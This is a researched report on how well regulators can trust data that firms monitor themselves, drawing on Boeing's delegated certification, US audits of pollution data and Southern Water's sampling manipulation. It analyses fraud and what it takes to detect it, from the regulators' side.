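The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed manufacturers' employees to make some of its certification decisions. For many years the FAA appointed these employees individually, and they dealt directly with its staff. In 2009 Boeing moved to Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which the company chose the employees and managed them in a special unit. They decided, on the FAA's behalf, whether Boeing's designs and aircraft met FAA rules.

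The system came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees with delegated authority said they had experienced undue pressure. The survey also found that 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

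The committee also found that these employees had not always passed on what they knew. In a simulator session in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly and judged the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing employees with delegated authority knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general similarly found in 2021 that the structure did not ensure that ODA personnel were adequately independent. The investigations don't prove that government engineers would have caught the fault. FAA's own engineers had an incomplete understanding of MCAS, partly because Boeing had not given them complete information about it.

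Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve individual members of the ODA units at large manufacturers and assign its own safety advisers to communicate with them. The act also bars supervisors from interfering with the members' work, with civil penalties for violations, and extends whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees.

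An expert panel required by the act reviewed Boeing in 2024 and found that reorganizing the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to choose whom to furlough first.

FAA nevertheless renewed Boeing's authorization for three years from June 2025. In September 2025 it proposed fines of $3.1 million against the company for safety violations. Among other things, FAA alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the ODA unit to approve a 737 MAX that the member considered non-compliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. Later that month FAA let Boeing resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, but only in alternate weeks. FAA inspectors issue them in the other weeks, which should make it easier to notice if Boeing's staff are more lenient.

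### Competence without independence

The systems differ most in who hires the observer and who decides when to observe.

| System | Who hires the observer | Who decides when to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke readings by a plant | The plant | Usually the plant, within the rules |
| Coke ovens under a state agency | The regulator, using a fee from the plant | The regulator, every day |
| Alaska vessels with full coverage | An observer company paid by the vessel | No choice, because every trip counts |
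| Other Alaska vessels since 2013 | An observer company paid by NMFS | NMFS |
| Boeing's ODA unit | Boeing, with FAA approval of individuals | Mostly Boeing's design and production schedule |

There is a good case for letting firms employ certified observers. Employees are on site when the regulator isn't, as the long hours of smoke reading at Dearborn show. They may also understand the equipment better than a visiting inspector, which matters for something as complicated as an aircraft. They are also cheap. The training company Opaque Smoke School lists renewals at $250 to $275, so keeping an employee certified for a year costs roughly $500 to $550 in fees, less than NMFS paid for a single day of observation at sea.

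Employing certified observers saves money, but it makes them dependent on the firm, and no competence test can remove that dependence. The employer can decide which day an observer works, how the report describes a doubtful result, and who gets promoted. Hiring observers from outside the firm doesn't necessarily help, as Gujarat's certified environmental auditors worked under similar pressure.

Certified people also sometimes falsify results outright. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Las Vegas Men Indicted for Falsifying Vehicle Emissions Tests*, prosecutors alleged that ten testers certified by the state of Nevada had each falsified large numbers of reports, more than 700 in one case. The state's computerized database, rather than the testers' certification, exposed the pattern.

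It therefore seems reasonable for firms to employ certified observers for frequent, routine measurements, provided that someone else can repeat them or check a lasting record. The arrangement is much riskier when a single judgement could delay a product worth billions and the regulator sees only the conclusion. In those cases, several protections can make the observer less dependent:

- Personal liability gives an observer a reason to refuse an order to lie. Under the Clean Air Act, as EPA summarizes it, a person who knowingly makes a false material statement in a required document commits a crime. This is a strong deterrent to inventing a reading, but a weak one to shading it. If an observer writes 20% when the plume looked more like 25%, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that it was deliberate.
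- A direct line to the regulator lets the observer report a problem without a manager's permission. It works best if contact is routine, as it is for Alaska's fishery observers, who have to complete agency briefings. A call to the regulator then doesn't mark anyone out as an informer.
- Limits on dismissal protect someone who reports bad news, but they have to cover pay, promotion and redundancy as well. Otherwise an employer can punish the observer without firing them.
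- Control over assignments stops the firm from choosing a lenient observer or a convenient day. The regulator can do this while the firm still pays, as at most coke ovens.

The regulator can also threaten to withdraw the certificate, but withdrawal penalizes only the observer. A smoke reader who gives in to pressure from a manager may lose the qualification, and the manager can then send another employee to smoke school.

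## What have audits of US self-reported pollution data found?

GAO reviewed self-reported pollution data in 1993 and 2021. In between, EPA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, investigated fraud at the laboratories that analyse samples. These audits examined records and the checks on them rather than taking new samples from the pipes, so they can show that data failed in particular cases but not how often. They found missing data, unrepresentative samples, honest errors and fraud. A check that catches one of these problems can easily miss the others.

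For the 1993 review, GAO surveyed the states authorized to run the wastewater and hazardous waste programmes. The hazardous waste programme requires landfills and similar sites to test the groundwater beneath them for leaks. In the wastewater programme, 38 of 39 states and territories replied, as did 42 of 47 in the hazardous waste programme. GAO also examined two EPA regions, run from Chicago and Dallas, which together had about 30% of the major facilities in the two programmes. The states were reporting on their own inspections, so the survey figures may be flattering.

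### Plants that filed no reports

Of the 38 wastewater states, 25 had no programme to look for plants that discharged without a permit. EPA's wastewater officials believed that large dischargers had already come forward, because neighbours and environmental groups could see them, and that any others were probably too small to matter.

Of the 13 states that looked for unpermitted dischargers, 11 found at least one between 1990 and 1992, and two found more than 100 each. Kentucky had taught over 27,000 people to spot them. One unpermitted discharger was a furniture manufacturer that knowingly released paint sludge and solvent into a ditch that drained towards a major recreational lake.

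All the dischargers Kentucky found were minor, which partly supports the officials' view. However, the hazardous waste programme had also assumed for a decade that firms would identify themselves. In fiscal year 1992 it started searching for firms that had not, which soon led to more than 45 civil enforcement actions and over $20 million in penalties. One truck manufacturer had been dumping paint and solvent waste behind its plant for ten years.

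### Samples that may not represent the discharge

EPA's guidance called for statistical methods to decide how many samples a firm should take, where and when. Neither programme required these methods, and permit writers used their own judgement. EPA's quality assurance staff told GAO that the lack of statistical sampling plans was the biggest cause of misleading results.

This can happen without dishonesty, for example if a plant always samples on Mondays but its dirtiest production runs are on Thursdays. Wastewater officials objected that statistical sampling would cost more, but acknowledged they had never compared the costs. The quality assurance staff thought plants with steady discharges might need fewer samples.

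Inspectors could have caught some of these problems by checking how plants took their samples. In 21 of the 33 states that answered a question about this, inspectors checked only occasionally or seldom, if ever, during basic inspections of major plants. In 14 of those 21 states, they also did not routinely check on visits where they took samples themselves. Officials GAO questioned in three of the 14 states agreed that this was a deficiency, but said they could not fix it and still carry out the number of inspections that EPA required.

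The hazardous waste states reported doing better, with 27 of 30 saying that they reviewed sampling very often during routine inspections. But when EPA staff observed an inspection in Oklahoma in 1990, the state inspector lacked proper sampling equipment and did not know the site's sampling plan well enough. The state's laboratory also had trouble analysing some samples because inspectors had collected them improperly, and a regulator cannot use such samples to verify a firm's figures.

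### Laboratory error and EPA's blind tests

EPA has tested permit holders' laboratories since the early 1980s. *Development of Statistics and Limits for DMR-QA Studies* (1985) describes the first two rounds. Each participant received concentrated samples, which it diluted with distilled water and could analyse for 26 of the substances that permits most often limit. EPA compared the results with acceptance limits to find laboratories that needed follow-up.

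GAO reports that the share of correct analyses rose from 74% to 87% over the first ten years, which still left about one in eight wrong. Laboratories did not know what was in the samples, but they knew they were being tested and could give the work to their best technicians, so accuracy on ordinary samples was probably lower. EPA officials agreed that disguising the test samples as ordinary ones would give more representative results, but thought it would be prohibitively expensive.

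Three members of an EPA committee on laboratory accreditation also worried that some laboratories might be sending the test samples to other laboratories and reporting the results as their own. Laboratories that cheated this way could score well even if their own measurements were inaccurate.

EPA's response to a bad score also depended on the region. Its Chicago office told states to watch or inspect laboratories that scored below 80% for two or three years. Another region used a threshold of 70%, and the Dallas office mainly inspected laboratories that scored 50% or lower and had a history of violations.

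The hazardous waste programme did not require any testing of laboratories. When the Chicago region tested 12 laboratories it did not know, four correctly identified or measured fewer than 80% of the substances. The third region tested three, and two scored below 20%. These samples are too small to represent the industry, but they show how poorly an untested laboratory can perform.

The wastewater tests continue. EPA's *DMR-QA Study 43* (2023) required major permit holders and selected minor ones to take part unless they had a waiver. Accredited outside companies graded the results. The grading company sends its report to the laboratory and the state, and the laboratory passes a copy to the permit holder (EPA, *What steps do I take after the proficiency testing?*). After any failed result, the laboratory must analyse new test samples and the permit holder must send the state a corrective action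 report (EPA, *What do I do if a laboratory receives a "Not Acceptable" result?*).

EPA's *What is the purpose of this DMR-QA Study?* lists two aims, ensuring the integrity of permit holders' data and evaluating laboratories. The tests are much better suited to evaluating laboratories. The test sample does not come from the plant's discharge pipe, so a laboratory can pass every year while its client samples at the wrong time or changes the results afterwards.

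### How people falsify data

GAO listed ways to falsify data at each of three steps. They differ in how much evidence they leave behind.

| Step | What someone can falsify | What is most likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The sample itself, by taking it at an unusually clean time or place, diluting it or letting it degrade | Often only a witness |
| Laboratory analysis | The measurement, by inventing a result or hiding a calibration problem | Tracing the result to worksheets and calibration records |
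| Reporting | The final figure, by making one up or changing what the laboratory found | Comparing the report with the laboratory's own records |

Falsified sampling can look exactly like error. A technician who deliberately leaves a sample unrefrigerated may get the same reading as one who forgets to refrigerate it.

In one 1991 case, two managers at a small city's wastewater plant told workers to falsify laboratory results to keep them within a certain range. The plant also falsified the laboratory worksheets to match, so an inspector comparing them with the reports would have found no discrepancy. But the state took its own sample, which disagreed with the plant's results, and then inspected the laboratory. Two employees confessed that the falsification had been going on for at least nine years.

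All 34 states that answered the question about wastewater said their inspectors at least occasionally took independent samples or split the firm's samples. Those checks can easily miss fraud. If a plant exceeds its limit only at peak production and falsifies only those results, a sample from any other day will match its reports. If this happens one day in ten, an inspector who samples on one random day a year has about a 39% chance of never sampling on such a day in nine years (0.9 to the ninth power).

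Splitting a sample also cannot show whether the plant diluted the water beforehand, because both halves come from the same bottle. When the two laboratories' results differ, the regulator still has to find out whether the firm or the regulator's own staff made the mistake.

### Why employees exposed most cases

EPA concluded about 15 criminal cases over falsified discharge reports in fiscal years 1989 to 1992. According to its enforcement officials, these generally began with anonymous calls or tips to inspectors from disgruntled employees. Dilution is hard to detect without a witness, because an inspector who arrives a month later sees only a plausible number. In one case still under investigation in 1993, an employee reported that staff at a power plant had diluted some samples with clean water. They had also allegedly taken others from a holding pond just after adding clean water to it.

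In *Laboratory Fraud* (1999), EPA's inspector general, Nikki Tinsley, cited a finding by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners that tips and complaints from fellow employees uncovered most workplace fraud. She recommended that EPA publicize its fraud hotline to laboratory staff, since people may find it easier to report misconduct to someone outside their organization.

But regulators also relied mainly on tips because they did little else to find fraud. Only three of the 38 states in the wastewater part of GAO's survey required fraud-awareness training for inspectors who did basic inspections. In 12 of 35 states, inspectors did not routinely check a plant's reported figures against its records during those inspections. Only eight of 38 states said they audited laboratories at least once every two years.

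### Was falsification rare?

Most officials in the two regions told GAO that they believed falsification was rare. The number of prosecutions doesn't show whether they were right, because 15 cases could mean that EPA caught all of 15 offenders or 1% of 1,500.

Maryland checked more thoroughly. It tried to inspect the laboratories that served major plants every 18 months, and its inspectors traced reported results back to the original records. Since 1989 it had completed or begun close to 30 prosecutions for alleged laboratory fraud, affecting about 90 facilities. That is roughly twice the number of federal criminal cases, although the federal count includes only concluded ones. One commercial laboratory with dozens of clients had a single analyst, who could not keep up with the work and fabricated results. At another, an inspector asked for records that did not exist, then saw the analyst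 go into the next room and start filling in a month's worth.

Later evidence from Arizona makes it less likely that Maryland's results were due only to its having worse laboratories than other states. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Promising Techniques Identified to Improve Drinking Water Laboratory Integrity* (2006) describes Arizona's unusually detailed audits of more than 140 laboratories that wanted its certification. The auditors found severe problems, including fraud, at 20 of them, about one in seven. Other states had audited some of the same laboratories and reported few deficiencies.

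The Arizona figure covers laboratories that test drinking water, and its 20 cases include "inappropriate procedures" as well as deliberate falsification, so it is not a national fraud rate. The inspector general used "inappropriate procedures" to mean unsound shortcuts that make a result falsely appear to meet quality requirements. Still, the contrast between audits of the same laboratories is strong evidence that ordinary audits missed serious problems. It also makes officials' 1993 belief that fraud was rare much less reassuring.

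Some of the problems Arizona found were plainly deliberate. One laboratory director, at a system operator's request, tore up a result that showed bacteria in drinking water and let the operator submit a new sample.

The inspector general's investigations of laboratory fraud rose from 12 in fiscal year 2000 to 58 in 2005. The increase might reflect more fraud or more reporting of it, because the cases began with referrals from laboratory employees and state or local inspectors.

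### Why laboratories cheat, and what happens to the data

Laboratories may falsify results to save money, and Tinsley described a shrinking market that gave them more reason to cut costs. The number of US environmental laboratories had fallen from 1,200 to fewer than 900, and one laboratory was losing work to competitors that bid less than its direct costs. Laboratories might also skip quality checks they considered needlessly strict.

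Changing who hires the laboratory does not remove this motive. EPA hires laboratories for Superfund, its programme for cleaning up contaminated sites, and by 1993 courts had convicted four of them. Most of the Superfund cases involved altered paperwork for samples that the laboratory had not processed in time. However, EPA can watch its own contractors more closely. EPA Office of Inspector General's *Fraud Controls for EPA's Contract Laboratory Program Are Adequate* (2017) found the programme's fraud controls adequate and praised its software for checking laboratory data. This finding does not apply to the laboratories that permit holders hire.

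A reported pollution level may be correct even if the paperwork behind it was falsified, but the falsification can make it impossible to know. In one of the inspector general's cases, a laboratory whose work affected 1.8 million people had altered instrument calibrations. Investigators have generally been unable to work out the health effects of such cases.

Fraudulent data can also continue to influence decisions after someone discovers the fraud. The testing company Intertek paid a $9 million fine for falsifying environmental results. Between 1994 and 1997, it had handled as many as 250,000 samples from 59,000 polluted sites. Yet the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Has Not Implemented Adequate Management Procedures* (2014) found that the agency had no working process for telling users about fraudulent data and reviewing the decisions based on it. Most regional staff who answered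 a survey did not know EPA had a policy on this.

### The 2021 review

By 2020, about 335,000 facilities held active wastewater permits, and about 60,000 of them had to monitor their discharges and report the results. EPA wanted to halve the share of facilities in "significant noncompliance", its category for serious violations, which include failing to report. GAO's *Clean Water Act* (2021) examined whether EPA's data could show progress towards that goal.

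Missing data were the largest problem. In February 2021, the national database held both permit limits and discharge data for only about 71% of the facilities required to report. The share of facilities whose discharge data reached the database ranged from 5% in Wisconsin to 99% in Florida.

Many of these gaps are weak evidence about the plants themselves. If a state sends a plant's report to EPA with a code that the database does not recognize, the database rejects the report and lists the plant as a violator for not filing. If the database lacks the plant's permit limits, it has nothing to compare the discharge with and cannot detect a violation.

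EPA reported that the quarterly rate of significant noncompliance had fallen from 20.3% in fiscal year 2018 to 16.4% at the end of 2020. GAO could not tell whether plants had become cleaner or record-keeping had improved. EPA's target for reducing missing reports implies that about 4,000 plants, roughly a tenth of those it tracked, were in significant noncompliance because of missing reports. Fixing data transfers could therefore lower the rate substantially without any change in pollution.

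EPA tried to estimate how much pollution plants had discharged above their limits, but abandoned the measure because large errors in a few facilities' data badly distorted the total.

The states' records of their own inspections and enforcement were also poor. In EPA's latest assessments, only two of 17 states met expectations for complete and accurate records.

EPA told GAO that there was limited evidence that the discharge data misrepresented actual discharges. GAO had not tested the data's accuracy itself, but pointed out that EPA had no statistical evidence for its confidence in the data. EPA had focused on getting data into the system and had no plan to assess their overall accuracy. In 1993, officials had believed on similarly weak grounds that fraud was rare.

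### What became of the recommendations

GAO made four recommendations in 2021. The third originally called for EPA to check a random sample of discharge data. At EPA's request, GAO changed it to call for a plan to determine the data's overall accuracy and completeness, but said it expected the plan to include such a sample. In January 2026, GAO listed only one of the four recommendations as implemented, and its notes on the other three were from December 2024.

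| Recommendation to EPA | Progress | GAO's status |
|---|---|---|
| Use random sampling when auditing state records | EPA was still working on a method | Open |
| Publish known data problems clearly | EPA improved its public website by April 2024 | Implemented |
| Plan how to determine the accuracy and completeness of permit and discharge data | EPA built a data accuracy dashboard for its regions and the states | Partially addressed |
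| Measure how much enforcement reduces pollution | EPA had internal figures but had not published them | Partially addressed |

EPA made slow progress on the third recommendation. In June 2022, it proposed to fix data transfers and develop a measure of pollution reductions by September 2025. In December 2022, it gave a single update for both the third and fourth recommendations, and GAO called the update "not responsive" to the third. By December 2024 the dashboard existed, but GAO had not yet seen a demonstration of it or discussed with EPA whether the data could be made public.

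Even with a good random sample, EPA would find just missing entries and copying errors if it only compared its database with the reports that plants had filed. It would miss a falsified report that a state had copied correctly. To find falsified reports, someone has to measure the discharge independently.

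## What happened when English water companies sampled their own effluent?

Until 2009, the Environment Agency, which regulates pollution in England, took its own samples of the treated wastewater (effluent) leaving sewage works. Since then, water companies have taken the samples and reported the results, under a scheme called operator self-monitoring. Its rules addressed several of the problems that GAO had found in the United States, but staff at one company, Southern Water, evaded them. A search of the company's emails later revealed how.

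### The rules

The Environment Agency's *Water companies* (2018) sets out the scheme's minimum standards. A works normally has to provide 12 or 24 samples a year, depending on its size and the pollutants in its permit. After meeting its numeric limits for 12 months, it can take fewer samples, in some cases only four a year, until it next fails to meet them.

Each company schedules the year's samples in advance. They must be spaced roughly evenly but taken on varying days and times, and the staff responsible for a works' performance must not be able to see the schedule. Whoever takes and analyses the samples must be accredited under the Agency's certification scheme. A company must normally report a failing result within one working day of getting it. The Agency audits the companies' procedures and can ask for their records, but the samplers still work for the company or a contractor it has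 chosen.

A works can sometimes pass despite a bad sample. Many limits come with a look-up table, which lets a works with 8 to 16 samples in 12 months exceed the limit twice. The table allows for chance, because the regulator needs a third bad sample to be 95% confident that the effluent exceeds the limit more than 5% of the time.

The rules also made an allowance for small works, where the flow can stop outside the morning and evening peaks. If a sampler found no flow, the company recorded a "no-flow event", with evidence such as a dated photograph. The sample then counted as compliant, and the company didn't have to take another. A parallel sampling programme under European law instead required the company to rearrange the visit if there was no flow.

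### How Southern Water staff made the outlets run dry

Southern Water runs 365 sewage works in south-east England, about 300 of which have numeric limits on their effluent. Ofwat (2019), the regulator that controls what water companies charge, found that Southern Water's staff had been predicting sampling visits and stopping the flow of effluent beforehand. The practice lasted from at least 2010 until 2017.

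Staff could easily predict the visits because the company coordinated the two sampling programmes. A machine collected the European sample over 24 hours and the self-monitoring sample was taken afterwards, so the first visit gave staff a day's warning of the second. One employee wrote in 2015, "Osm always taken after urban", using the company's shorthand for the self-monitoring and European programmes. Staff also circulated lists of when the next samples were due. As late as December 2017, operational staff were receiving sampling dates with instructions to keep them confidential or delete them.

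When staff expected a sampling visit, they took wastewater away by tanker, recirculated it within the works, diverted it early into storm tanks or switched off pumping stations. According to an internal report from February 2013, tankers were stopping any flow from leaving the Warnham works and would continue until someone had taken a sample. Eight days later, the company recorded a no-flow event there. Warnham had failed earlier samples, and Ofwat thought it would very likely have failed again if the effluent had been flowing.

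The scheme's main safeguards were of little use against this. A photograph would show an outlet that really was dry, and an accredited laboratory could not test a sample it never received. Southern's written sampling procedures largely matched the Agency's guidance, so an auditor who checked them would have found little wrong. The results from samples that did reach the laboratory may well have been accurate, but they were unrepresentative because staff had kept some of the likely failures out of the record.

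### How it came to light

Employees exposed most of the US cases, but nobody at Southern came forward. Ofwat saw emails from staff who were clearly uncomfortable and felt under pressure. The first page of the company's whistleblowing policy had a warning in bold type that anyone whose disclosure proved malicious or misleading could face disciplinary action.

The regulators' requests for documents exposed the practice instead. In December 2016, the Environment Agency told Ofwat that it was investigating Southern's compliance data. In June 2017, Ofwat demanded documents on how the company ran its works and reported on them. While collecting these in November, Southern found irregularities in the sampling and started an internal investigation. The outside lawyers who led it searched about 3 million emails and attachments for terms such as "no flow" and "next sample". Southern told Ofwat about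 the investigation in March 2018.

The company then reviewed all 584 no-flow events recorded between 2010 and 2017, using emails, tanker records and flow data. It gave 99 a high probability of being artificial and 71 a medium probability, together 29% of the total. Some of the other 414 may also have been artificial, because Southern also rated events as low probability when it had little evidence about them. Southern made these judgements itself, although outside consultants reviewed the method.

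A few suspect events could change the annual results considerably, because Ofwat counted failed works rather than failed samples.

| Year | Failed works, as first reported | Failed works, counting high-probability events | Failed works, counting high and medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 5 of 298 | 11 | 12 |
| 2014–15 | 3 of 295 | 5 | 6 |
| 2015–16 | 2 of 293 | 6 | 6 |
| 2016–17 | 2 of 293 | 2 | 3 |
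| 2017–18 | 2 of 309 | 3 | 4 |

Over the five years, the company had reported 14 failures. On the widest count there were 31.

### Managers and incentives

Ofwat concluded that senior managers in the wastewater operations division had colluded to hide how the works were performing, and that staff across the division accepted data manipulation as normal. Some employees felt that senior managers were pressing them to create no-flow events.

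The board heard a different account, and its April 2016 minutes recorded that two failed works was the company's best performance in 15 years. Ofwat thought that board members might not have known what was happening, but criticized them for not ensuring that the figures were reliable. The division that ran the works also checked their performance, so nobody independent challenged the data.

Southern had a strong financial motive. Ofwat reviews prices every five years and attaches rewards and penalties to performance. For 2015 to 2020, Southern owed no penalty under one measure if works serving at least 99.9% of the population met their permits. If the figure fell to 99.8%, it owed the maximum of £16.8 million for that year. A single failed works serving just 0.2% of the population could therefore cost it the full amount. Southern reported 100% for 2015–16, but the corrected figure was 97.41%.

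Ofwat calculated that the manipulation had saved Southern £75 million in such penalties. In 2019, the company estimated that fixing the permit problems at its works that needed capital spending would cost about £26 million. Those repairs might not have prevented every failure, but hiding the problems apparently saved the company more than fixing them would have cost.

There is less evidence about what individuals gained. Southern found little direct evidence that front-line staff were rewarded for creating no-flow events, but it acknowledged that incentive schemes for senior managers might have encouraged the practice. It later agreed not to pay bonuses for personal wastewater targets if the company missed its own wastewater targets.

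### A £37.7 million penalty that became £3 million

Ofwat decided that a penalty of £37.7 million, or 6.7% of Southern's wastewater turnover, was appropriate. It reduced the fine to £3 million because the company agreed to give customers £31.7 million in rebates and to return some other money early, a step Ofwat valued at £3 million.

The other £91.2 million was for performance penalties that Southern should already have incurred, adjusted for the delay. Together with the £31.7 million, it made up the total of about £123 million that customers were to receive over five years from April 2020.

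Southern would have owed most of that total, the equivalent of £91.2 million, even if it had reported truthfully. Being caught raised the bill by £37.7 million, to £128.9 million. On these terms, a company that cares only about average cost would gain from concealment unless the chance of being caught was at least 71% (91.2 divided by 128.9). The legal maximum fine, 10% of turnover or about £55.9 million, would have lowered that threshold only to 62%.

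This calculation leaves out the cost of the investigation, the damage to the company's reputation and any criminal penalties. It also uses figures that nobody at Southern had in 2010. Still, it suggests that fines of this size cannot deter concealment on their own when the underlying penalties are so large and discovery is uncertain.

### The criminal case

Ofwat did not decide whether anyone had committed a crime. In 2021, a court fined Southern a record £90 million for nearly 7,000 illegal sewage discharges, but the prosecution over sampling took much longer.

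The Environment Agency announced the prosecution in July 2026 in *EA commences criminal proceedings against Southern Water*. It alleges that Matthew Wright, a former chief executive of Southern Water, and three other former employees conspired to defraud the Agency and Ofwat between 2012 and 2017 by creating artificial no-flow events. The offence carries a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. Wright's solicitor told reporters that Wright "denies all wrongdoing", according to IBTimes UK's *Ex-Southern Water CEO Charged with Faking Tests to Dodge £45m Fines*.

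Wright argued that the Agency could prosecute only environmental offences created by statute, which would have ruled out a fraud charge. Lord Justice Popplewell (2026) rejected this argument in *Matthew Wright v Medway Magistrates' Court*. He held that the Agency can bring prosecutions that support its functions, and that prosecuting serious fraud of the kind alleged would help to prevent the pollution that the fraud was meant to conceal. The ruling decided only whether the Agency could bring the charge, and the case returned to the magistrates' court.

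The judgment also contains a different estimate of the gains. The Agency says that Southern estimated the avoided penalties at about £45 million, and that the Agency's own estimate is higher. Ofwat's estimate of £75 million is also higher than Southern's.

Southern faces dozens of separate charges of breaching its permits between 2013 and 2017, according to LBC's *Former Southern Water boss among four charged over conspiracy*. In Reuters' *Former Southern Water CEO charged with fraud for ‘manipulating’ wastewater testing* (2026), the company said that an internal investigation had uncovered the failures in 2017 and that it had reported them as soon as it identified them. Southern did find the failures itself, but it did so while gathering documents that Ofwat had demanded.

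### What honest samples can miss

Ofwat's findings cover only Southern, so they do not show whether other companies created no-flow events at the same rate. Even at Southern, the suspect events were a small share of the samples required. If each of its 300 works with numeric limits had to be sampled 12 times a year for eight years, the total would be 28,800 samples, and the 170 suspect events would be about 0.6% of them.

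But even honest sampling can give misleadingly good results, because the rules make it hard for a few samples to reveal a breach. A works that provides 12 samples a year fails if three or more exceed the limit. If its effluent is over the limit 10% of the time, twice what the look-up table is meant to allow, it has only about an 11% chance of failing each year, assuming the samples are independent and taken at random times. Even a works that is over the limit 20% of the time would pass more often than not. An accurate continuous instrument would identify both.

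The timing of samples can also hide problems. Under the Agency's guidance, the normal sampling window is 9am to 3pm on weekdays, and a works that must provide 12 samples a year needs only one from outside it. The window covers 18% of the week and misses the evening peak in sewage flow, so a works that treats sewage poorly in the evenings could still have an excellent record.

Effluent samples also don't measure wastewater that never goes through treatment. Ofwat found that Southern's works at Eastchurch had recorded no breach of its numeric effluent limits for at least ten years. But its permit also required it to treat 219 litres per second before diverting any flow to its storm tanks. The pipes were too small for that, and for many years a board across the channel sent wastewater to the tanks at much lower flows. As a result, the works released wastewater into the environment more often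 than it should have.

### Tighter checks

Southern began rescheduling no-flow samples in January 2018. The Agency's guidance of May 2018 still counted them as compliant, and the Agency began requiring every company to reschedule them only in the 12 months before July 2026. The Agency says it has also started shadowing the companies' sampling teams and, in 2026, taking its own samples to compare with theirs.

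Rescheduling removes most of the benefit of a dry outlet, since the sampler will come back. But staff who know the date can still make the effluent cleaner than usual that day. Shadowing tests whether samplers follow the correct procedure, though they are likely to be more careful when an official is watching. The Agency's own samples are the most promising of the three changes. These samples will work as backchecks if staff don't know when to expect them. A lasting gap between the Agency's results and a company's would be hard to explain, because both sets of samples will come from the same works.

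### From self-monitoring to "open monitoring"

In 2024 the government set up the Independent Water Commission, chaired by Sir Jon Cunliffe, to review the water sector. According to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission's final report in July 2025 recommended "significant reform" of operator self-monitoring. The government went further and promised to replace self-monitoring with open monitoring.

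Water UK, the companies' own industry body, had called for an end to the scheme for several years, according to its *Monitoring and operator self-monitoring*. It argues that the public has no faith in the results, whatever the scheme's efficiencies, but does not concede that the results are wrong. An honest company gains little from good results that nobody believes. Ofwat had made a similar point in 2019, when it said that Southern's misreporting damaged the reputation of companies that had reported truthfully.

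It is less clear what will replace the scheme. Water UK describes open monitoring as "not fully defined" and expects a wider range of checks, sampling and data. In March 2026, a member of parliament asked whether there was a date for ending self-monitoring. The minister Emma Hardy replied that the government was committed to ending it and would develop an approach based on more digital and automated monitoring (Hardy, 2026, *Water*). Hardy also expected more inspections, some unannounced, to reduce the reliance on self-monitoring (Hardy, 2026, *Water Companies*). Water UK says inspections more than doubled in 2025.

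Some of the data will come from new river sensors, which companies will place upstream and downstream of the points where sewage enters the water so that anyone can compare the readings in near real time. Water UK warns that the sensors are not precise enough to check substances such as ammonia against permit limits, and that they measure only some of the pollutants that permits cover.

Dilution is one reason precision is such a problem. Suppose effluent makes up 5% of a river's flow below a works, and the ammonia limit is 3 milligrams per litre. If the effluent contains 4 milligrams per litre instead of 3, the concentration in the river rises by only 0.05 milligrams per litre. A sensor would have to measure that change reliably, and someone would have to rule out other sources between the two sensors, such as farm runoff. River sensors can help show where the water is getting worse, but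 a regulator would still need to measure the effluent to prove a breach.

England has monitors on every storm overflow, the outlets that release rainwater and sewage when the system is full. The monitors record when an overflow is discharging, but they do not measure the quality of treated effluent, which operator self-monitoring covers.

### The law in late 2026

In its January 2026 White Paper, the government accepted many of the Commission's recommendations. The Independent's *Water companies face biggest overhaul in a generation as new regulator unveiled* (2026) reported that a single new regulator would replace Ofwat and take over from three other bodies. The regulator would have a chief engineer and bring back hands-on checks of infrastructure. Ofwat was unlikely to close before 2027.

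Progress since then has been slow. On 4 November, *Reforming the water sector* (2026), a report by the EFRA Committee of MPs, who oversee environmental policy, noted that the government had yet to publish its transition plan and that a Water Bill would follow. The committee wanted the new system in place by 2030, with clear standards for inspections, secure funding from the industry and "sufficient verification of data supplied by companies". A day later, *Communities to get a stronger say over billions of pounds* (2026), from the environment department, Defra, still described the bill's powers as yet to come. The bill has also grown to cover other questions. For example, Business Quarter's *Water Bill widens state ownership options* (2026) reported that it would lift limits on how much of the major companies the government can own.

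Companies were therefore still sampling their own effluent in November 2026, more than a year after the government had promised to stop them. The main obstacle may be a lack of staff and money rather than the need for a new law. The Agency introduced self-monitoring by writing it into permits, so in principle it could take the work back by changing them, but it would then have to do the sampling itself. Southern alone would require 3,600 visits a year, at 12 samples for each of its 300 works with numeric limits.

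## What do independent measurements show about self-reported pollution?

Researchers can only tell how accurate self-reported figures are in general by comparing them with a second source that the reporting firm doesn't control. They have used inspectors, satellites, aircraft and public air monitors.

A gap between the two sources doesn't prove that anyone lied. The firm may not have known about the problem, or its estimation method may give low answers. The second source may also be wrong. A gap that grows when the reporter has more to gain from a low figure is one sign of deliberate underreporting, because a merely faulty method should err by about the same amount whether or not the firm is close to a limit.

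### Norwegian firms that audited themselves

The cleanest comparison comes from Norway, where the environmental protection agency randomly chose which firms would audit themselves and which it would visit. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle 2012; published in a journal in 2013) describes the experiment, which Telle helped the agency set up. It covered about 2,000 firms that imported goods such as electronics, toys and construction products from Asia. The rules concerned hazardous substances in those goods, and the agency had hardly enforced them before 2007.

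Over about three years, the agency collected 420 self-audits and made 114 on-site audits. Both used the same form, which asked what the firm knew about the rules, what substances its products contained and how it handled hazardous waste. The firm filled in the form for a self-audit and posted it to the agency, while an official filled it in during the visit for an on-site audit. Agency staff then judged from the completed form whether the firm had broken a rule.

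The on-site audits found at least one violation 54% of the time, and the self-audits 30% of the time. Because assignment was random, the two groups should have had about the same true rate of violations. Self-audits therefore missed about 44% of the violators that a visit would have found ((54 − 30) / 54).

Telle calls this evasive reporting, but acknowledges that some firms may not have known the rules and that the two types of audit may pick up different kinds of violation. The agency didn't record how serious each violation was, so the missed ones could have been minor. The 44% figure comes from importers answering questions about their products, so it may not apply to a factory that measures its own emissions.

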